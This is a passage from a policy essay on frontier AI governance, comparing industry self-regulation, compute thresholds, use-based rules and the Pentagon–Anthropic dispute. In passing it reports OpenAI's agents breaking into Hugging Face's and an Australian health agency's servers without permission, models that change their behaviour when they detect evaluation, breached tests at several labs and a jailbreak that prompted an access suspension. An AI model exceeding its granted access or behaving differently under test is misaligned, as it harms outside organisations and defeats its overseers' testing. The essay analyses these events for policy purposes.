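METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need to include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under a voluntary arrangement, no evaluator can require a company to allow any of this.

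Better access would only partly help, because nobody is very good at testing AI yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very hard to generalise beyond the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. Rost adds that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

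An outside evaluator can check whether a company is doing what it said it would do. That is simpler than certifying that a model is safe, which the evaluator can't do, and it is still very useful. An outsider with access to OpenAI in June wouldn't have needed any new science to ask which tests the monitoring software covered.

### The chemical industry's promise

Other industries have tried regulating themselves for much longer than AI companies. The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

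Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices for running plants safely and reducing pollution, but companies set their own targets. A code might require "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much. Each year, every company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote their paper.

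King and Lenox used the programme to test two theories. Many economists expected it to fail because careless companies could join to improve their reputation and then do nothing. Other scholars thought it could work without punishment because companies would absorb new values, learn better methods from each other and feel ashamed to lag behind their peers.

The economists' prediction was more accurate. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the researchers had compared 1,500 chemical companies, adjusting for plant size and products. Members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

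This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because companies chose whether to belong to the association, and those with the most difficult pollution problems may have had the most to gain. But if the programme was working well, members should have improved faster, and they didn't. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified similar weaknesses and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry.

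The industry's account is more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% and their greenhouse gas emissions by 14%, both relative to output. Responsible Care has also changed since the 1990s, and since 2002 it has included certification by outsiders. But the emissions figures don't compare members with other companies, so nobody can tell from them how much of the improvement is due to Responsible Care and how much to new equipment or the law.

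The 2023 AI commitments were very similar to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years. Both set out what companies should work on without defining how much was enough, and both let companies judge their own progress. Good and bad companies could sign the same document and look alike to outsiders. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to self-regulate, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

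### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear operators set up a stricter system in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, regularly inspect and rate every plant. Chief executives learn the ratings at a private meeting of their peers, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

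INPO can also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but it rarely has to because every operator knows that it can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down.

By the end of the 1990s, American reactors had far fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns than in 1980, and the country has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. People usually give INPO some of the credit, but its share is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO has also failed at times. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

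| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company? | The company itself | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | An auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the results? | The trade association | Other operators' chief executives, and sometimes the NRC | The company's board |
| What happens to a company that does badly? | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs and possibly a shutdown | The accord sets no penalty |
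| Can a regulator use the findings? | The programme gave regulators no such role | Yes | The accord gives regulators no such role |

### What these cases show about AI

King and Lenox chose Responsible Care as a leading example of self-regulation without sanctions, and INPO is famous largely because it seems to have worked. The two cases show that an industry can police itself fairly well, and that a large and detailed programme can still achieve little. Because they aren't a random sample, they can't show how often either result occurs.

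Comparing INPO with Responsible Care also doesn't show which part of INPO made the difference. INPO had peer inspection, penalties and a regulator behind it, while Responsible Care had almost none of these. Rost's comparison of six ways to govern AI has the same problem. The most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he can't separate the effects of capability from those of oversight, and he offers his patterns only as hypotheses.

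Published AI incidents are a biased record, because limits that hold rarely make the news and failures can stay hidden, as the Medicare breach did for weeks. The incidents show that company limits can fail badly, but not how often they fail.

A stricter version of the accord, with peer inspectors who could report to a regulator, would be closer to INPO, but it might still work less well for AI. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their methods. An AI company that let in a rival's inspectors could lose its lead. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like because they could compare dozens that had been running for years. An evaluator testing a new frontier model may have nothing similar to compare it with.

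## Can lawmakers know enough and act in time?

If expert evaluators find frontier models hard to judge, most lawmakers will find them even harder to judge. A government that sets limits for every developer could easily set bad ones. This is a serious argument for leaving limits to companies, even if one doesn't trust their motives.

### The case against acting on poor information

Developers work with a model for months before anyone else sees it. They can watch it in training, repeat a test that gave an odd result and change a safeguard the same day. A legislature learns about the model later, mostly from the developer, and may need years to respond. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act's duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027. American regulators spent a decade building their methods around systems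 that make predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that they will need new tools for AI that generates text and images.

A mistaken law does more damage than a mistaken company policy because every company has to follow it. Suppose five companies isolate their AI agents in five different ways, and one method leads to far fewer escapes, so the other four companies copy it. If a law had made all five use the second-best method from the start, nobody would have found the best one.

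Leaving limits to companies works only if they try different things and other people can see the results. The test breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show that separate policies can share the same weakness. Developers can also miss what their own models are doing, but they know more than Congress does. A law that specified exactly how to isolate an agent would probably be out of date before it took effect.

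### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described a general problem with controlling new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Open-weight models make late changes harder still, because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

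Britain, for example, waited to regulate AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a parliamentary committee that in 2016 wanted more study before regulation, and a government paper of July 2022 that said "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". ChatGPT came out four months later. The government set up an institute to monitor the risks in 2023, and the party that won the 2024 election promised to regulate the development of the most advanced models. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill to do so.

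Better knowledge doesn't lead to a law by itself. Britain knows much more about frontier models than it did in 2022 but still has no law on how companies develop them. Ignorance was part of the reason, but successive governments also hoped that light regulation would attract AI companies.

### How the compute threshold aged

The compute threshold is a useful test of the objection, because several governments adopted it and it began to age almost at once. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher for reporting to the government. The New York and California laws also use 10²⁶, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*

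Lawmakers wanted to find the few models that might be dangerous without examining thousands that weren't. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why the amount of computation used in training suited this purpose. Models trained with more computation had generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so reaching 10²⁵ takes about 53,000 of these chips for a week, which nobody does by accident. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that governments can also track chips and electricity on this scale.

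But computation is only a rough guide to danger. More of it usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction usually brings new abilities, and new abilities usually bring more risk, but each of these links has exceptions. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted the threshold to be only a first filter. Models above it would be examined more closely to determine what safeguards they needed.

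Better algorithms make training computation a less accurate filter. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after about three years and four months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶. Changes made after the main training run can also improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by five to twenty, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite.

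Then developers found that letting a model compute for longer before it replied improved its answers. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1's small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover. Other leading developers soon copied the method.

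Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers the rule of thumb that using ten times more computation per task improves a model's performance about as much as using five times more (10^0.7) in training. Giving a model 10,000 times the usual computation per task amounts to four of these tenfold increases, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. By the same rule, a model just under the European threshold needs only about 27 times the usual computation per task to perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations.

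Ord warns that many methods stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase. Extra computation helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check. That probably includes hacking, because a break-in either works or doesn't. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European, American and British thresholds and finds that none includes computation spent after training.

The threshold also catches too many models. Sexton reports that at least 30 had passed 10²⁵ by June 2025, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that 239 will have passed even 10²⁶ by 2030. Most of those will presumably be well behind the best models by then. So the same threshold can miss a small reasoning model and still catch an ordinary large one, and moving it to reduce one error would increase the other.

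### What could replace it

Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from extra computation per task. He admits this would complicate the rules and make the boundaries less clear. Sexton would let officials designate models by their capabilities, as the EU already can and as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed. Capabilities are more closely tied to the danger, but nobody can test them until a model is at least partly trained, so regulators can't use them to decide which training runs to watch from the start.

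Ansari looks at ways to govern models while they are running. Of 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A covered company would have the same duties before, during and after a training run, so this approach suits internal deployment. It could have covered OpenAI's tests in July without anyone measuring the models. But it could miss a small company with a cheap new method, and o1-mini makes that easier to imagine.

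The compute threshold has worked poorly as a definition of danger but better as a first filter. The EU Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission classify models below it as posing one. In the United States, an election ended the threshold before technology could make it obsolete. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

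### Regulating uses and preparing for harm

If lawmakers can't define a dangerous model, they could regulate how people use models instead of the models themselves. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for something close to this in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think estimates of catastrophic risk are too poorly grounded to justify restrictions that reasonable people reject.

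They also think restrictions on models would fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep such models scarce. If it succeeded, most businesses would depend on a few companies' models, and one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Windows.

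Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare to limit harm and recover from it, which they call resilience. For biological weapons, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For hacking, it includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix security flaws. These defences work no matter who built the model, and even if the attacker used no AI.

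Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to get. They estimate that restrictions can keep the most advanced AI abilities from the public for a few months at most. They also point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws faster than any human for years. Many of these tools were free for anyone to download, and defenders used them to make software safer.

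Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest against trying to keep a capability secret for ever. But they accept that keeping it secret for a few months can help if defenders use the time to fix flaws. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. A slow government may find that harder than passing one law for ten companies, so the objection that governments act too slowly applies to resilience too.

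In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also assumed that a system would prove itself in less important settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. That assumption now looks weaker, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving them access. The attack shows that a system can do damage before its owner decides to trust it, though not that a catastrophe is likely. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects could be gradual at first but not stay that way.

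Rules about uses can work well when the harm is easy to describe. Sexton's example is the Take It Down Act, a US law that makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent. It punishes the distributor, so it doesn't need to define a frontier model. Other uses are harder to define. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law might label all AI in insurance as high-risk, whether it decides claims or just reads scanned forms. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules about uses can be more burdensome than rules about models, because they can discourage every business that might adopt AI.

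The government can restrict AI models even without a statute. By August 2026, the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before any harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A statute that Congress had debated would be less extraordinary than orders like these on the third criterion.

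### What technology rules have cost

The American laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term effect on investment. Some of the best evidence on earlier technology rules concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that half as many new apps arrived in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

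Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect. In the first version of their paper, from 2018, they estimated that the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American deals. The American comparison helps to rule out worldwide changes in investment as the cause, but the result covers only the law's first months.

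These losses are large, even if the law didn't cause all of them, and neither study measures the value of the privacy people gained. But the results may not apply to frontier AI, because GDPR also covered tiny developers. A $20,000 compliance cost would put an app that earns $5,000 a year out of business, while $20 million would be only 1% of a $2 billion research budget. The studies therefore give a strong reason not to place the same duties on small developers as on OpenAI, but much less evidence of what duties would cost OpenAI.

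Some restrictions have done a lot of harm because the government misjudged the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that in the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But clear rules can also help an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the US drone rules of 2016 with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots, although they don't compare the US with a country that lacked such rules.

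### Writing law under uncertainty

Lawmakers can make the Collingridge dilemma less severe by learning about a technology earlier or by making their rules easier to change later. Compulsory disclosure helps them learn earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty is arguably the main purpose of a frontier AI law for now. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licences for models, also support transparency duties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help however AI develops. Lawmakers' lack of knowledge is therefore a poor argument against compulsory disclosure, though it may still count against stricter rules.

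Badly drafted disclosure duties can still miss important events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds significant limits in the European duty to report serious incidents. It argues that events like the Hugging Face breach could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

Delegated rule-making lets an agency update the details without a new statute. The EU can adjust its compute threshold this way, and Ritchie and colleagues want Britain to have a flexible regulator that works from broad principles. But the agency would need experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the US government has enough. Regulatory capture is also a risk. And a threshold for training computation, even if updated monthly, wouldn't count the extra computation that o1-mini uses to answer a question.

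A law can also state the result it wants and leave the method to companies. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid disasters causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. That duty would have made as much sense after o1's release as before, but the threshold for deciding which developers it covered would have made less. The duty would also have let companies try different safeguards and compare the results.

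A company can't be sure in advance what a court will call reasonable, and a regulator that can't tell whether safeguards are adequate may have to wait for an accident before enforcing the duty. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* still calls for an enforceable standard, and objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

Expiry dates force legislators to look at a rule again. Every five years, for example, Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. But useful laws can expire too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share warnings about hacking, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it.

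Lawmakers who wait for proof are also making a decision, and it can be a harmful one. The Los Angeles Times column notes that people had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-19th century, but the federal government didn't regulate coal dust until 1969. Examples like this show that American regulation often comes late, but not that early regulation is usually right, because a list of neglected dangers leaves out the technologies that people feared for no good reason.

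*Radical Optionality* argues that a government needs years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI. A government that waits for proof of danger before starting will be late, even if it passes a law overnight. This is a good reason to hire experts and collect information now, but a weaker reason to restrict models now.

### Which mistakes can people undo?

Whether lawmakers should act now or wait depends a lot on which mistake would be harder to undo. Suppose a rule costs society $3 billion a year, and there is a 5% chance that the danger it prevents is real and would cause $40 billion of harm a year. In a year, lawmakers will know whether the danger is real. If they can end the harm then, the expected cost of waiting is 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion, so waiting is cheaper than adopting the rule now. If waiting would make ten years of harm unavoidable, its expected cost is $20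 billion, and they should act now.

Many harms from AI are closer to the first case. Biased hiring software or bad advice from a chatbot can do lasting damage to individuals, but the incidents accumulate gradually, and a regulator or court can make the company change its product. People learn a lot from such incidents, so the objection that lawmakers know too little is strong here. Laws about uses and liability are usually better than limiting models before lawmakers have seen the problem.

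The harm from ordinary hacking can be only partly undone, since a company can rebuild its servers but can't make stolen data private again. Resilient systems and a short delay before an AI model's release can limit much of this harm.

The case for acting early is strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, or letting agents escape to computers their developer doesn't control. Comparing the results of different companies' policies is a poor way to learn about these risks, because the first bad result could be the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that DNA screening would help against a pandemic whether or not AI was involved. But by their own account, governments have invested little in resilience, so it is risky to rely on such defenses alone.

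Rules can also cause irreversible harm. If a rule delays a medicine, repealing it later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that temporary powers over AI would become permanent. A limit on one dangerous kind of release, with an expiry date, would be fairly easy to drop if the danger proved imaginary, but a licensing requirement for every capable model would be harder to drop because both the agency issuing the licences and the companies holding them would have reasons to keep it.

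## Who should have the last word, companies or governments?

Even a company that judged every risk correctly would be deciding for people who never asked it to. Many supporters of legal limits for everyone care about this as much as safety.

### The argument from legitimacy

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Limits on powerful AI affect many people who have no dealings with the company that sets them.
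2. People who must live under a decision should have some say in it, at least through representatives they can remove.
3. The public can't elect or remove a company's executives, but it can vote out legislators.

Therefore, legislators should set the most important limits. The argument for this applies to wise executives as well as greedy or careless ones, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk of extinction.

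A defender of companies can reply that customers have a say because they can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit", as opposed to "voice", which means trying to change an organisation from within. Exit works fairly well for someone who dislikes how often a chatbot refuses to answer, but it did not protect Hugging Face or the Australian health agency, because OpenAI's agents could break into both organisations whether or not they were customers.

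The second premise is too strong if it means that the public must approve every business decision. A company that declines to sell something usually imposes nothing on anyone, and we don't normally think voters should be able to force it to. The argument is therefore strongest when a company's choice puts strangers at risk, and much weaker when the company only refuses to sell a product.

An American law would give people in Kenya no more say over AI than they have now, since they can't vote for the US Congress or for OpenAI's board. Even American voters have only limited control over AI policy, because they choose between candidates who differ on dozens of other issues.

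### How a large company can gain from a rule

The first serious objection to giving governments the last word is regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because they can shape it for their own benefit. If a rule costs each member of the public a dollar, nobody has much reason to read it, but the few companies that gain from it will pay lawyers to defend it.

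A rule can benefit large companies without any corruption if it imposes the same fixed cost on every developer. Suppose each must spend $6 million a year on audits and paperwork. That comes to 2 cents per customer for a company with 300 million paying customers, and $200 per customer for a company with 30,000. An open-weight project that gives its model away has no customers to charge.

The large company may even profit from the rule. Suppose the rule closes small rivals with combined sales of $100 million, and a fifth of those sales go to the large company. If half of that $20 million is profit, the company earns an extra $10 million, or $4 million after paying $6 million to comply. It would have a reason to lobby for the rule even if the audits made nobody safer.

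Open-weight developers couldn't meet some duties however much they spent. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models, but a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Unless Congress made an exception, the requirement would effectively ban developers from publishing the weights.

### What the companies have asked for and opposed

OpenAI's record fits Hinton's complaint that companies support regulation in general but oppose specific regulations. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for federal law. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, although the licensing agency he had asked for would presumably have required something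 similar.

Anthropic has also changed its position, but in the other direction. In July 2024 it wouldn't support SB 1047 unless legislators removed most of the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that mostly requires disclosure. By November 2026 it wanted Congress to let the government block training and releases.

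Meta and Google opposed SB 1047 too, and in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Both companies can afford any likely compliance bill. If rules simply helped the largest firms, both should have welcomed them, so regulatory capture can't fully explain what companies want, though it may explain part of it. For example, a single federal law would save them from following fifty different state laws, but it might also replace strict state laws with a weaker one.

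### Keeping a rule from favouring the largest firms

A size threshold removes much of the problem. If developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from paying for the audits, the small rivals in the example stay in business, and the large company pays its $6 million and gets nothing in return. California's SB 53 already puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above that amount.

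A smaller problem is that a threshold might discourage companies just below it from growing. A company that makes 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would need $60 million of new sales to cover $6 million in compliance costs. Legislators can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties.

Exemptions for small developers would also let them publish dangerous models. But small developers need exemptions mainly from duties with a fixed cost. A ban on one specific act, such as publishing a model that has helped testers design a biological weapon, costs almost nothing for developers who never planned to do it. Congress could exempt small companies from the paperwork and still apply the ban to everyone, as long as small companies had a cheap way to find out whether it covered their model.

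A regulator that earns a fee for each model it approves has a reason to approve models. Congress could instead charge developers a fee based on their size, which they would owe whatever the regulator decides. Congress could also make senior officials wait a few years before working for a company they have regulated.

Making rules in public makes it easier to see when an industry is steering its regulator. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and explain the final version, and a court can strike down the rule if the explanation is poor. A small developer can then read what OpenAI asked for and object. Large companies can still afford more lawyers to write their comments, which limits how much this helps.

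Leaving limits to companies doesn't avoid the industry's influence, because the industry then decides everything. But a law captured by the industry can shut down a competitor, which a company's own policy can't do. This is a good reason to write the law carefully and to keep expensive duties few.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other serious objection is that officials may abuse their power over AI. In 2026 the US government gave critics plenty of material.

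American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and kill people without a human deciding each time. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see how the military used Claude. At first, the Pentagon didn't treat the terms as a security risk. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

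That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy millions of location records, too many for its staff to read, and have an AI system turn them into a file on each person.

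On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats don't fit together well, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

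Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. He made the argument from legitimacy, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

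Amodei had already said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement was over the narrower question of whether a supplier could restrict how its product was used. Anthropic thought it could sell a tool on condition that the buyer didn't use it for certain things, as many software companies do. The Pentagon thought a supplier shouldn't be able to set limits beyond those in the law.

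The Pentagon has a better case than its language suggests. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. According to a Pentagon official, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Commanders would not want to make that call during a battle. This is a reason to buy from another supplier, but the government did much more than that. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

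### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Pentagon's legal basis | A procurement power that dates from 2010 | A supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | In March, paused the sanctions | On 8 April, refused to pause the designation |
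| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Practical effect | The wider sanctions were unlawful | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. In her earlier ruling, Lin wrote that if the department was concerned about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

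The majority in Washington, however, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. They thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They also rejected the free speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

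Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The older statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 act refers to "any person". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, so in its view both rulings could be right.

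The evidence for the Pentagon's fear looks thin, though. Lin found that Anthropic can't change a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before use. The Washington majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A future Claude could still refuse an order in an emergency, but so could any other company's model.

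On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government also looked likely at the time to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

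### Why both sides can cite the dispute

People who side with the Pentagon can argue that a contract shouldn't decide how a democracy fights. If Americans want to ban autonomous weapons, Congress can pass a law that binds the military whichever supplier it uses. Anthropic, in contrast, could drop its terms whenever its leaders changed their minds or were replaced.

People who side with Anthropic can reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects the public only if legislators have already banned the dangerous ones, and Amodei argued that they hadn't. When Anthropic tried to fill the gap, the government punished it, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The two had reportedly agreed on safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". In any case, Anthropic's refusal couldn't stop the military from using another company's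 model for the same purposes.

The sanctions may also weaken self-regulation elsewhere. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This should especially worry people who prefer voluntary limits, because such limits require companies to be free to say no.

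But the two sides want very different general rules. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. That rule applies to all suppliers, and its purpose is to remove limits. So a general rule doesn't necessarily make AI safer.

### The June access order

The government used a different power against Anthropic on 12 June, issuing the export-control order that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave only verbal evidence of the jailbreak that seemed to worry them. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that government bodies and others had spent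 thousands of hours before launch trying to get past the model's safeguards, and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier releases.

The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. It had lasted 18 days. The concern may have been mistaken, or Anthropic may have fixed the problem. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the government never published a standard for the models to meet.

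The government may have had good reasons to act quickly and say little. A jailbreak that really unlocked dangerous hacking abilities could spread online within hours, and a public explanation might teach people how to use it. Any workable law would need some kind of emergency power. Anthropic accepted this in the same statement, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute.

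### Law and official discretion

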